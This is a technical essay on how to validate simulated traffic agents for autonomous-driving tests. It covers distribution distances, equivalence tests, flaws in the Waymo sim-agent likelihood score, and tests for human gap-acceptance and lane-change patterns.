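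A permutation test follows the same principle. With one rollout per scene, the tester repeatedly swaps the labels "recorded" and "simulated" for entire scenes chosen at random and recomputes the distance. If the observed distance is larger than 95% of the distances after swapping, the difference is significant. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) calibrates a Wasserstein-type test by permutation because permutation gives strong guarantees for finite samples.

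A distance also needs a baseline, since two finite samples of real traffic never match exactly. The tester can split the recorded scenes into two random halves and measure the distance between them. If a simulated sample of the same size is as close to one half as the halves are to each other, this measure cannot distinguish the simulation from real traffic.

In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) present PHASE, a motorway model whose agents learned by driving among copies of themselves instead of imitating recorded driving. They passed 33,398 trajectories from private motorway recordings, along with corresponding simulated ones, through the encoder of a network trained to forecast motion. They then measured how far the simulated features were from the recorded ones, using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as a baseline.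 PHASE was closer to the recordings on every distance. Its Fréchet distance was 5.52 against 6.35 for the IDM, its energy distance was 0.0186 against 0.0233, and its maximum mean discrepancy was lower at every kernel width they tried.

Trying several kernel widths makes the result less likely to depend on one lucky choice. But Qiu and colleagues give neither error bars nor a distance between two samples of real traffic, so the size of the improvement is unclear. PHASE would have removed about 60% of the IDM's avoidable error if two real samples were 5.0 apart on the Fréchet measure, but only 13% if they were almost zero apart.

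Precision is the share of simulated trajectories that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real trajectories that the simulation covers. Precision was 0.9690 for PHASE and 0.9684 for the IDM, a difference of about 20 trajectories in 33,398, which is well within what chance could produce. Recall was 0.9999 for both. Since the IDM only follows the car ahead, a recall this high suggests the measure is too lenient to be informative.

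The missing baseline matters even more for small samples. Bi and colleagues compare speeds over five-second windows. With ten simulated cars and one decision per second, each window has about 50 values. If speeds were spread evenly over their eight bins, two independent samples of 50 from the same distribution would have a Hellinger distance of about 0.19. The true baseline could be much higher, because a car's speed hardly changes in five seconds. Their results of 0.307 for REARL and 0.346 for a rule-based model are therefore hard to interpret.

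REARL also monitors the speed distribution and the spacing between cars during the run. When either drifts too far from the recordings, a language model adjusts the simulated drivers, so the score on those two measures is closer to calibration than to validation. The average time headway, which does not trigger corrections, rose from 7.7 seconds with the rule-based model to 22.9 seconds, or more than half a kilometre at motorway speed. Bi and colleagues describe this as more conservative driving. The increase also shows that correcting speed and spacing can greatly change another part of the behaviour.

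### Testing whether a model is close enough

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester sets a margin $\theta$ beforehand, the largest difference that would be acceptable, and assumes that the model is at least that far off until the data show otherwise:

$$H_0: D\ge\theta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: D<\theta$$

Rejecting $H_0$ is then evidence that the model is close enough. The test is harder to pass with a small sample, and a good model no longer fails because a large sample reveals a trivial error.

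The simplest equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. Suppose the tester will accept an error in mean speed of up to 0.5 m/s in either direction, and the simulated cars are 0.2 m/s too fast. If resampling by scene gives a standard error of 0.1 m/s, the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36 m/s. The model passes because this interval lies inside the margin, even though an ordinary test would call the difference significant. If the standard error is 0.4 m/s, the interval runs from −0.46 to 0.86 m/s. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the model does not pass the equivalence test because the interval extends beyond the margin.

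Liu and Gandy extend the idea from means to whole distributions by using the MMD as the distance. One of their tests uses a normal approximation and can pass too many bad models when the margin is small. Another uses resampling, which controls the rate of false passes but needs more data to pass a good model. Both assume independent observations, so a tester would have to adapt them to scenes before using them on traffic.

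Choosing the margin is the hard part. Liu and Gandy suggest setting it to the smallest difference that allows the test to reach a chosen power. A smaller sample then leads to a wider margin, for reasons unrelated to safety. For simulated traffic, it would be better to base the margin on the intended use, for instance by finding how large an error in following distance would noticeably change the number of crashes in a test of driving software. An MMD of 0.01 between learned features has no such interpretation, which is a good reason to set margins in metres and seconds where possible.

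### A model that yields at random

Even a well-designed equivalence test can pass a useless model if the tester pools the wrong quantity, as with the agent that turned left at random. In a simpler version of that example, half of the drivers at a give-way line face a short gap and always yield, while the other half face a long gap and never yield. A model that yields at random half the time also has a pooled rate of 50%, so comparing the pooled rates can't reveal the error, however many scenes the tester collects. Comparing the gaps separately doesn't help either, because the simulation starts from the recorded gaps.

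A joint test compares the combinations of gap and action:

| | Short gap, yields | Short gap, goes | Long gap, yields | Long gap, goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real drivers | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Random model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The Hellinger distance between these two rows is 0.54 and the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.46, both very large. A classifier given only the action can't exceed 50% accuracy, but one that is also given the gap can reach 75%.

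A conditional test compares yielding rates separately for short and long gaps. It needs very little data here, since real drivers yield in all ten of ten independent short-gap scenes and the random model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing the same. The conditional test is also safer when the simulator generates its own traffic, because the simulated gaps may differ from the recorded ones. A joint test could then fail because of the gaps even if the simulated drivers respond to each gap correctly.

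Including every available feature in one joint test can hide errors. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) cites a result that, with a very large number of features, the ordinary energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. The random model has the right mean and variance for both gap and yielding, but the wrong connection between them. A test on these two features detects this error easily, while an energy test on hundreds of features could miss it. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which connections matter, and can only include features that the log contains.

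*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) comes close to a conditional test but does not carry one out. It presents NeuralNDE, a simulator trained on recordings of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and compares 100 hours of simulated traffic with the recordings, using the Hellinger distance and the KL divergence. NeuralNDE accurately reproduced the distributions of speed and of distance between vehicles, and it matched yielding behaviour much better than SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator. The 100 hours contain 900,000 time steps, but the simulator ran in episodes of at most an hour, so there were far fewer separate runs than time steps.

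For yielding, Yan and colleagues selected vehicles that slowed to below 5 mph at the entrance and recorded the distance and speed of the nearest conflicting car in the roundabout. This gives the distribution of gaps among drivers who yielded. Safety depends on the reverse, the probability of yielding at a given gap. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(\text{gap}\mid\text{yield})=\frac{p(\text{yield}\mid\text{gap})\,p(\text{gap})}{p(\text{yield})}$$

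The random model would fail this comparison because half of its yields occur at long gaps. A model that yields at half of the short gaps and never at long ones would pass, because all its yields occur at short gaps, as real drivers' do. Yet in that model, half of the drivers who should wait pull out in front of a nearby car. The comparison doesn't detect this because the factor of one half cancels in Bayes' rule. Reporting the overall share of drivers who yielded would reveal the error, since the model yields in 25% of scenes and real drivers in 50%.

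### Close distributions and frequent crashes

The evaluation of BITS, an earlier simulator, used Wasserstein distances to compare simulated and logged speed and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), pooled over a whole dataset. Montali and colleagues found that this type of measure showed "limited sensitivity" in their own experiments. They also object that the Fréchet distance reduces an entire dataset to one mean and one covariance matrix, so a single badly simulated scene barely affects it. Partly for these reasons, WOSAC scores each recorded future against rollouts of the same scene.

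More recent results show how much a pooled distance can miss. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested several simulators on a random 2% of the Waymo validation scenes (about 880). They pooled speed, turning rate and distance to the nearest road user over all moving agents, and computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between the simulated and recorded data. They also counted the scenes in which a moving agent collided. Their own method, CRAFT, steers an existing simulator, here CAT-K, away from moves that a second network rates as unreasonable.

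| Simulator | Speed | Turning rate | Distance to nearest | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2% |
| GUMP | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.114 | 36.3% |
| SMART | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.0056 | 15.1% |
| CAT-K | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.0053 | 15.7% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.0069 | 10.8% |

The 5.2% for the log presumably reflects errors in the recorded boxes, since real cars do not crash in one nine-second scene out of twenty. The pooled distances identify GUMP, which is furthest from the log on every measure and has the most collisions. They are much less useful for choosing among the better simulators, because a closer match on spacing does not mean fewer collisions. CAT-K matches the log's spacing most closely but has three times as many scenes with collisions as the log. CRAFT has 31% fewer such scenes than CAT-K but matches the spacing less closely, which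 Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute to a preference for safer distances.

This is probably because collisions take up very few frames among thousands of uneventful ones. In a histogram of distances, they add only a little to a bin that also contains queues and ordinary close passes.

The same weakness appears within a single simulator. In *RADE*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with an adjustable level of risk on recordings from a German roundabout and ran 1,000 episodes of 30 seconds at each risk setting. They report that the pooled distances between vehicles and the yielding distributions stay close to the recordings at every setting, and that speeds follow the same overall trend with slight deviations. Yet the share of episodes with a crash rises from 20.6% at the lowest setting to 50.6% at the highest. Even the lowest setting produces roughly one crash every two minutes,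 far more than any real roundabout.

The distributions stay stable while the risk changes, which suggests that they hardly constrain the crash rate. Wang, Yan and colleagues present this stability as evidence that the traffic remains realistic, a conclusion it supports less well. Post-encroachment time, a conflict measure defined as the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, does change. The probability density for intervals under 0.4 seconds more than doubled, from 0.030 at the lowest setting to 0.064 at the highest.

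## Likelihood of the recorded future under repeated simulations

A comparison that pools all scenes can't detect a model that yields at random. WOSAC scores each scene separately, by estimating how likely the recorded future is from 32 simulated rollouts with the same start. If a real driver yielded at a short gap, a model that always yields there gives that decision a probability of 1, while a model that yields at random half the time gives it 0.5. The score therefore tests more directly whether agents behave like people in a given scene.

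### From 32 rollouts to one number

Ideally, a tester would compute the average negative log-likelihood of the $N$ recorded futures,

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(\text{future}_i\mid\text{history}_i),$$

where $q$ is the probability under the simulator. Montali and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't work in practice. A full future contains the positions and headings of up to 128 road users at 80 steps, which is far too many numbers for estimating a probability from samples. Many models can also generate futures without being able to calculate how probable a given one is. WOSAC therefore reduces each future to a few features, such as speed, and estimates their probabilities from the rollouts.

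Entrants simulate each test scene 32 times for eight seconds and upload the trajectories. The scoring software computes the features for every road user in every rollout. For each road user and feature, it sorts the simulated values into bins to form a histogram, with a small amount added to every bin so that none has zero probability. It then looks up the probability of the bin that contains each recorded value. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score for one scene as

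$$S=\sum_{d}w_d\left[\prod_{(a,t)\in V}\hat P_{d,a}\!\left(k^{*}_{d,a,t}\right)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

Here $k^*_{d,a,t}$ is the bin that contains the recorded value of feature $d$ for road user $a$ at step $t$, $\hat P_{d,a}$ is the histogram from the rollouts, $V$ is the set of road users and steps with a valid recording, and $w_d$ is the weight of the feature. The bracket is a geometric mean, equivalent to averaging the logarithms and exponentiating the result. The final score is the ordinary average over all scenes.

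*Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the features and weights of the 2025 version. The last column shows the results of the paper's own model, SMART-R1.

| Feature | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.387 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.408 |
| Turning rate | 0.05 | 0.522 |
| Change in turning rate | 0.05 | 0.661 |
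| Distance to nearest road user | 0.10 | 0.392 |
| Time to collision (vehicles only) | 0.10 | 0.830 |
| Any collision (yes or no) | 0.25 | 0.971 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.682 |
| Any departure from the road (yes or no) | 0.25 | 0.955 |
| Any red light run (yes or no, vehicles only) | 0.05 | 0.982 |

The weighted total is 0.7858. Collisions and departures from the road contribute 0.48 of that, mainly because most road users, simulated or recorded, neither crash nor leave the road. In 2023 each of these two features had twice the weight of any other feature, and their combined share of the total weight has since risen from about 36% to 50%.

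The traffic-light measure was new in 2025, and it depends on signal states, the least reliable part of the log. An agent that waits at a light wrongly recorded as red loses points if the real driver set off.

### Does the order of events count?

Descriptions of the histogram differ. Waymo writes that the software builds it "at each step for each object", which would mean 80 histograms per feature for each road user. Montali and colleagues write that they treat the steps as independent of time, which could mean 80 histograms or one for the whole run.

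The scoring software pools the simulated values from all time steps into one histogram for each road user and feature. Each histogram holds 32 × 80 = 2,560 simulated values, and the software scores the 80 recorded values under it. The 2023 results show this. Montali and colleagues entered the log itself, copied 32 times, and it scored 0.561 on speed. With a separate histogram for each step, all 32 copies would have fallen into the same bin as the recorded value, and the copied log would have scored almost 1 on every feature. Emerge Lab, a research group that rebuilt the score for its PufferDrive simulator, also pools the steps by default. According to a note in its code, the copied log would reach about 1.0 if the histograms kept the steps separate.

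A small example shows the effect. Suppose a run has four steps and there are three speed bins. The real car drove slow, slow, slow, medium. One rollout is slow, slow, medium, medium, and another is slow, medium, medium, fast. Of the eight simulated values, three are slow, four are medium and one is fast, so the probabilities are 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125. Ignoring the small addition to each bin, the likelihood of the recorded speeds is

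$$\left(0.375\times0.375\times0.375\times0.5\right)^{1/4}\approx0.40 .$$

If both rollouts copy the log exactly, the probabilities are 0.75 for slow and 0.25 for medium, and the likelihood is

$$\left(0.75^3\times0.25\right)^{1/4}\approx0.57 .$$

Even an exact copy scores well below 1, because a single histogram has to cover the whole run. In general, if a road user spends a share $p_k$ of the time in bin $k$, the copied log scores

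$$\prod_k p_k^{\,p_k}=e^{-H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

A car that stays in one speed bin scores 1, and a car that divides its time equally among four bins scores 0.25. The best possible score therefore depends on how varied the recorded driving was, and scores from different sets of scenes are not comparable.

Two rollouts of medium, slow, slow, slow would also score 0.57. A driver who slows down for a crosswalk and then speeds up can have the same speed histogram as one who speeds up towards the crosswalk and brakes after it. Montali and colleagues pooled the steps so that a model wouldn't have to reproduce each action at exactly the recorded moment. Pooling is reasonable for a driver who pulls away a second late, but it also removes much of the information about whether an action was a response to something.

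The copied log gets the highest possible score on average, apart from tiny effects of the amount added to each bin, because a histogram that matches the recorded values maximises their likelihood. A perfect model of human driving would score lower. Suppose half of all drivers would wait at a junction and half would go. A perfect model would then wait in about 16 of the 32 rollouts. If the recorded driver waited, the likelihood of the recorded speeds is about 0.5 under the perfect model and 1 under the copied log. Nobody knows what a perfect model would score on the whole dataset, so the gap between the best entries and the copied log doesn't measure how much the entries could still improve.

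### Scores since 2023

In the 2023 results, a random agent that placed every road user at almost the same spot near the tested vehicle scored 0.155. Agents that kept their last recorded speed and heading scored 0.287. The best entry, MVTE, scored 0.645, and the copied log scored 0.722. On time to collision alone, the random agent scored 0.734 and the copied log 0.881. The random agent probably scored this high because the software computes time to collision only for a road user that is following another, so most values are the same for any model.

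These numbers are out of date because Waymo has changed the score several times. The official results of the 2023 competition used an earlier version, and Waymo made the collision and off-road calculations more accurate that December, according to its *Sim Agents (v0)*. In March 2024 Waymo introduced smoother estimates of speed and acceleration and began checking for collisions with rounded shapes instead of rectangular boxes. The 2025 version added the traffic-light measure and limited the time-to-collision measure to vehicles. MVTE scored 0.645 in the 2023 results but 0.7469 in Ahmadi and colleagues' comparison, so a higher number in a newer paper may reflect only a newer version of the score.

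On the 2025 version, SMART-R1 led the leaderboard with 0.7858 when its developers submitted it. TrajTok had 0.7852, and SMART, the basis for SMART-R1, had 0.7814. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for their model, RLFTSim, but they set the traffic-light term to 1 for every model to include older entries. With the same adjustment, SMART-R1 would also score 0.7867.

Such small differences are hard to interpret. Ahmadi and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.0003 for a score on the full validation set, and SMART-R1 leads TrajTok by 0.0006. A paired comparison on the same scenes could show whether a lead of that size is real, but it would still be too small a lead to matter to a developer choosing traffic for a safety test.

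Emerge Lab's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* gives reference scores for 229 scenes without recorded collisions or off-road events. The copied log scored 0.832, a version of SMART 0.805 and random driving 0.485. Agents trained by driving among copies of themselves, rather than by imitating people, scored 0.737. That closed almost three quarters of the gap between random driving and the copied log, although their motion was not very human. On the speed and turning features they scored 0.319, against 0.606 for the copied log and 0.214 for random driving. They made up for this by staying on the road and avoiding collisions. They also received their destination as an input, which WOSAC entrants do not. A respectable total is therefore weak evidence that agents drive like people, and the separate feature scores are more informative.

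As Waymo's *Challenges* page explains, the company held no formal challenge in 2026, but researchers can still submit models to the leaderboard.

### The entrant drives every vehicle

WOSAC requires a separate model for the vehicle under test, but the scoring software treats that vehicle like any other road user. Because entrants upload finished trajectories for all road users, including the vehicle under test, the simulated agents are never tested with outside driving software.

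The organisers also had to rely on the entrants' own reports to check that the agents reacted at every step. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that MTR+++, which had the third-highest score, replanned only every two seconds and didn't separate the tested vehicle from the rest. Their own Wayformer model, when it repeated its most probable future, scored 0.575 if it replanned twice a second but only 0.338 if it replanned ten times a second, as the rules require. The score probably fell because a model trained to predict whole paths from recorded histories accumulates errors when it keeps restarting from its own output.

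A high WOSAC score is thus evidence that agents continue recorded scenes plausibly when the tested vehicle behaves much as such vehicles do in the log, but only weak evidence about how they would respond to unfamiliar driving. Montali and colleagues suggest running entries against driving software that the entrant doesn't control. ReactSim-Bench makes a more limited change by giving the recorded vehicle a new path.

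### Collisions and labelling errors

Cornelisse gives the most detailed critique of the score in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. She objects that collisions and off-road events carry half the weight, although the score is supposed to measure resemblance to human driving and most human driving involves neither. The scoring software also records only whether a road user collided during a rollout, so one brief contact counts as much as repeated crashes.

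To demonstrate this, Cornelisse took scenes without recorded collisions or off-road events, where the copied log scored 0.82, and added artificial collisions to the copies. The score fell to 0.57 when every rollout contained one collision, but barely changed when she put many collisions into a single rollout.

If the recorded road user didn't collide, the collision likelihood is the share of rollouts without a collision. If the simulated road user collides in all 32 rollouts, this likelihood drops from 1 to almost 0, and because its weight is 0.25, the total score falls from 0.82 to 0.57. If it collides in only one rollout, the likelihood is 31/32 however many collisions that rollout contains, and the total score falls by less than 0.01.

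The experiment is less damaging than it looks. A model that crashes in every run is much worse than one that crashes in one run out of 32, however long the vehicles overlap in that run. After a real crash, the drivers would normally stop, so the rest of the rollout matters little. One could even argue that 0.57 is too high for a model in which everybody crashes within eight seconds. Cornelisse is right, however, that a yes-or-no measure can't distinguish a scrape from a severe crash. Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, also want the measure to include the frequency and severity of collisions.

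Her objection about the data is stronger. She examined recorded trajectories in 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes and found that 4.2% contained a collision and 16.3% contained an off-road event. She attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors, which is very plausible.

The off-road figure of 16.3% is harder to judge because some of it may be ordinary behaviour that an agent ought to reproduce. A driver who turns into a driveway may cross the mapped edge of the road, and a pedestrian on the pavement is outside the drivable area even when the log is correct. Waymo restricts the time-to-collision and traffic-light measures to vehicles but doesn't mention doing so for the off-road measure.

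Cornelisse then compared two imaginary drivers, one that copies the log exactly and one that follows the same paths but never registers a collision or leaves the road. The second driver scores 0.72, which she says would rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The rank is only illustrative, because she used nine features and training scenes, while the 2025 leaderboard uses ten features and test scenes.

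The copied log scores about 0.83 on 10,000 validation scenes in Emerge Lab's benchmark, so the second driver's 0.72 is a loss of roughly 0.1. If each mismatched trajectory lowered the score only by its own share of the average, the loss would be about 0.25 × (0.042 + 0.163) = 0.05. The geometric mean may account for some of the difference. Emerge Lab's code adds 0.001 to each count for yes-or-no features, so a recorded collision that occurs in none of the 32 rollouts has a probability of about 0.00003. Under the formula above, a single bad box that creates such a collision for one of eight road users reduces the collision likelihood for the whole scene from 1 to 0.27, even if the other seven match perfectly.

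The score doesn't necessarily push models towards bad driving. If the boxes of two parked cars overlap throughout the log, a model that leaves both cars parked reproduces the false collision without any bad driving. Cornelisse's second driver loses points in that case only because Cornelisse switched off the collision flag without moving the cars. The problem is more serious for moving traffic, where a model can gain points by learning when the labelling software tends to make boxes overlap.

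### Should agents reproduce mistakes?

Montali and colleagues' objection to filtering out collisions also applies to the idea that a faultless driver deserves a high score. WOSAC aims to match real traffic, including the mistakes road users make. If simulated road users never made mistakes, driving software that handles other people's mistakes badly would pass its tests. Cornelisse acknowledges this aim but says she is mainly interested in evaluating software that drives a car, for which collisions are failures.

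For simulated traffic, the reply is right in principle, but it applies only to real mistakes, and nearly all recorded collisions in this dataset appear to be errors in the boxes. Montali and colleagues note that the dataset has few examples of rare driving and suggest adding more collisions and close calls. Until these are added, the collision score can show that agents crash too often, but it can hardly show whether they make the mistakes that people make.

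The formula also works against the stated aim. Suppose that in a certain situation a share $r$ of real drivers leave the road, and a model does so in a share $q$ of its rollouts. For a scene with one driver, the expected likelihood is

$$r\,q+(1-r)(1-q).$$

If 30% of drivers leave the road ($r=0.3$), a model that matches people exactly scores 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, while a model whose drivers never leave the road scores 0.70. The model that omits the mistake therefore scores higher, unless the history shows which drivers will make it.

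The average negative log-likelihood, which Montali and colleagues started from, doesn't have this flaw. Its expected value is lowest when $q=r$, and it becomes infinite for a model that gives zero probability to something real drivers do. The flaw arises because WOSAC converts the log-likelihoods back to probabilities before averaging over scenes. Taking the geometric mean within a scene reduces the bias but doesn't remove it; with two independent drivers in the scene, the best value of $q$ is about 0.16, half the real rate.

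This considerably weakens the reply to Cornelisse. For rare mistakes that nobody could foresee from the first second of a scene, a model scores best by making fewer of them than people do. The score does reward variety in other respects. Montali and colleagues found that Wayformer scored 11% higher with 32 different rollouts than with 32 identical ones.

Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and off-road events as hard constraints, separate from the measure of human-likeness. Separating them is a good idea because safe driving can offset unnatural movement in a combined score. But a hard constraint would suit driving software better than simulated traffic, which needs to include the errors that the software has to handle. A tester could instead report the collision rate alongside the other features and compare it with a reliable real rate. Cornelisse also asks for measures that account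 for timing, which is sound because the pooled histograms largely leave it out.

### When the commonest outcome wins

Xiao and colleagues found that a related use of likelihood favors common outcomes more strongly. They studied longer simulations, in which road users enter and leave the scene, and counted the arrivals in each short interval. In their example, 68.5% of the recorded counts fall into the lowest of five bins, 22.8% into the second and the rest into the other three.

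Earlier work had scored the simulated counts under the distribution of recorded counts. A simulator that can't add any road users always produces a count in the lowest bin, so its likelihood is 0.685. A perfect simulator produces each count as often as it occurs in reality. Some of its values fall into improbable bins, which brings its likelihood down to

$$\exp\left(\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\right)\approx0.42 .$$

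Xiao and colleagues report an average negative log-likelihood of 0.993 for the perfect simulator, but their own probabilities give 0.874, which is the value used to calculate the 0.42 here. With either value, the simulator that never adds anyone scores better than the perfect one.

The same thing happens with the distance at which road users enter the scene. About 34% of the recorded distances fall into the outermost of ten bins. A simulator that places every arrival there has a likelihood of 0.337, compared with 0.157 for a perfect simulator.

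The fault arises because the calculation reverses WOSAC's. It scores simulated values under the recorded distribution, so a simulator does best by always producing the most common value. WOSAC scores recorded values under the simulated distribution, so a simulator that never produces an arrival would score very badly whenever the log contains one. The official eight-second score doesn't count arrivals, since entrants simulate only the road users present at the start. The finding is therefore not a direct objection to WOSAC's leaderboard, although the bias against rare mistakes in the previous example has a similar effect.

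For the arrival counts, Xiao and colleagues switched to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, the simulator that never adds road users gets 0.82. This ranks the two simulators correctly, but 0.82 is still high for a simulator that can't do the task. Xiao and colleagues left the entry and exit distances out of their overall score.

### Training on the score

Developers have begun to train models directly on the WOSAC score. Pei and colleagues started with SMART, which builds trajectories by choosing half-second movements one at a time from a fixed set. They first trained it to imitate the log, then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. The reward was the official score minus 0.77, roughly the model's average at that point, so rollouts that scored below that earned a negative reward. A penalty kept the model close to its earlier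 behaviour, and a final round of imitation training followed.

On 2% of the validation scenes, the score was 0.7734 after the first round of imitation, 0.7740 after reinforcement learning and 0.7746 after the final round. Scaled to a sample of this size, the standard error that Ahmadi and colleagues report for the full set is about 0.002. The differences are less uncertain than that because the models ran on the same scenes, but gains of 0.0006 are still weak evidence that each stage helped.

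For RLFTSim, Ahmadi and colleagues had to solve the problem that 32 rollouts produce only one score, which doesn't show which of them were good. They recomputed the score with each rollout left out in turn and set the reward for rollout $i$ to

$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_{-j}-S_{-i},$$

where $S_{-i}$ is the score without rollout $i$ and $N$ is the number of rollouts. The reward is positive if removing the rollout hurts the score more than removing an average one. On the full validation set, this training raised the score from 0.7804 to 0.7830, about eight standard errors. When they rewarded the model only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, the score fell to 0.7786.

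The score did improve, but the training was designed to increase it, so in traffic engineering terms the score has become part of the calibration. Testing on new scenes doesn't guard against a model that has learned to exploit the formula, because training and testing use the same formula. If the reward ignores the order of events, favours omitting unpredictable mistakes and sometimes treats labelling errors as collisions, training can push a model to fit those flaws, and its test score will rise.

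So far there is little sign that this has done much damage. Both methods keep the model close to one trained on human driving, and the changes in the score are small. Results for the distance between the best rollout and the log are mixed. SMART-R1 had the lowest distance among the leading entries it was compared with, at 1.29 m, but in RLFTSim the distance rose slightly, from 1.302 to 1.315 m, while the score improved. Ahmadi and colleagues concede that scores may have levelled off partly because the measure is inadequate, rather than because the simulators are nearly perfect.

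A developer who trains on the WOSAC score therefore needs a different test for validation, one that measures something the reward leaves out, such as whether simulated drivers brake at the right moment, which gaps they accept, or how they respond when another vehicle behaves differently than it did in the log.

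## Tests for known patterns of human driving

Researchers have measured many patterns in how people behave in traffic. For example, a pedestrian is more likely to cross in front of a car six seconds away than one three seconds away, and drivers on a motorway sometimes change lanes to let another car join. To check whether simulated agents do the same, a tester defines the pattern precisely and measures it the same way in recorded traffic and in the model's output.

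Gap acceptance is a common example. A gap is the time until the next car arrives, and a road user accepts it by going first. The tester sorts the recorded decisions by gap length $g$ and fits a curve to the share of people who go:

$$P(\text{accept}\mid g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g-g_{50})/b}}$$

Here $g_{50}$ is the gap that half of the people or agents accept, and $b$ sets how gradually acceptance rises with the gap. Suppose $b$ is 0.5 seconds for both groups, but $g_{50}$ is five seconds for people and four for agents. Then 12% of people would accept a four-second gap, compared with 50% of agents. An agent that yields at random fails the test because its acceptance rate is the same at every gap.

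Counting correct predictions is a poor substitute for comparing the curves, because a model that always makes the most common choice can score higher than one that varies as drivers do. Displacement error has the same problem. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), for example, reports that its model predicted gap acceptance correctly in 83.6% of cases. Some models output only a probability of accepting the gap, while others output a whole path. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) uses a framework that can turn such a probability into paths by mixing the outputs of two models, one trained on accepted gaps and the other on rejected gaps.

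The conditions in a pattern's definition should be known before the road user decides. *Assessment of cyclists yielding to pedestrians at an unsignalized zebra crossing* analyses drone video from Germany and finds that cyclists who arrive faster are less likely to yield. A tester could check whether simulated cyclists do the same. Cyclists in the same video who slowed down were more likely to yield, but this pattern is less useful because slowing down is usually part of yielding.

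### Three patterns on two motorways

In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) applied the method to three models that predict vehicle paths. CSP-LSTM is a neural network that takes neighbouring vehicles into account. IPBT combines candidate paths and revises them if they would lead to a collision. BIP-KM infers each driver's goal from past motion and ignores the surrounding traffic. The tests used data from two motorways, US 101 and the more congested I-80, in NGSIM, a US government collection of filmed trajectories. Each model received three seconds of history and predicted one vehicle's next five seconds, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

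To study who passes a merge point first, Srinivasan and colleagues computed the joining car's lead time at one to five seconds before the merge:

$$L=\frac{d_h}{v_h}-\frac{d_m}{v_m}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the merge point and $v$ is the speed, while $h$ denotes the car on the motorway and $m$ the car joining it. If the joining car is 60 m away at 20 m/s and the motorway car is 100 m away at 25 m/s, the joining car has a lead of one second. In the recordings, the car with a clear lead always went first. All three models matched the human curve on both motorways with a coefficient of determination ($R^2$) above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match.

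Passing this test is very weak evidence that a model's drivers respond to one another. BIP-KM passed it without considering any other vehicle, and two cars that keep constant speeds will arrive in the order that the lead time predicts.

Courtesy lane changes are harder to reproduce because the driver has to react to the joining car. Srinivasan and colleagues counted a conflict when the two cars would reach the merge point within one second of each other. They used Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, to check whether motorway drivers changed lanes at different rates with and without a conflict. On US 101, the human rates differed significantly over the five seconds before the merge (p = 0.0367). None of the models showed a significant difference. CSP-LSTM predicted the fewest lane changes in merging situations on both motorways, even though it had the lowest RMSE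 at five seconds (4.5 m, against 5.6 m for IPBT and 6.2 m for BIP-KM).

The human pattern is itself uncertain, though. Only one of the ten comparisons, across two motorways and five time windows, was significant (p = 0.0367). If the comparisons were independent and there were no real effect, at least one would have a p-value this low about 31% of the time. The windows overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but a tester would want firmer evidence before failing a model for not showing this pattern. The significant result came from US 101, which only 111 vehicles joined in the data analysed. Human drivers on I-80 showed no significant difference in any window, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to congestion.

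They also analysed only each model's most likely prediction. Suppose a model correctly gives a 30% chance of a lane change when there is a conflict and 10% when there isn't. Its most likely prediction is to stay in the lane in both cases, so the test would record no courtesy. For simulated agents, the tester should instead count lane changes over many sampled rollouts.

The remaining pattern is that drivers change to a faster lane to avoid a slower car ahead. Srinivasan and colleagues measured the time to collision (TTC), the distance to the slower car divided by the closing speed. On US 101, people changed lanes more often when the TTC was low, at least over the longer time windows. On I-80, the rate of lane changes was fairly steady across TTC values. CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM reproduced the US 101 pattern reasonably well, but IPBT predicted a steady rate on US 101, much like the human rate on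 I-80. All three models did poorly on I-80 in windows longer than one second.

Srinivasan and colleagues checked the gaps left during these manoeuvres by counting how often a vehicle came within 0.3 m of another. This happened in fewer than 1% of merging interactions, but generally more often in the models' predictions than in the recordings. Some of the excess may have occurred because the other vehicles were replayed and could not move away.

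### The right manoeuvre, then the right margins

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) proposes testing driver models in two stages. The tester first checks whether the model chooses a manoeuvre that people choose in that situation, and then whether it keeps human safety margins while carrying out the manoeuvre. The second stage leaves out runs that end in a crash and uses different measures for different manoeuvres.

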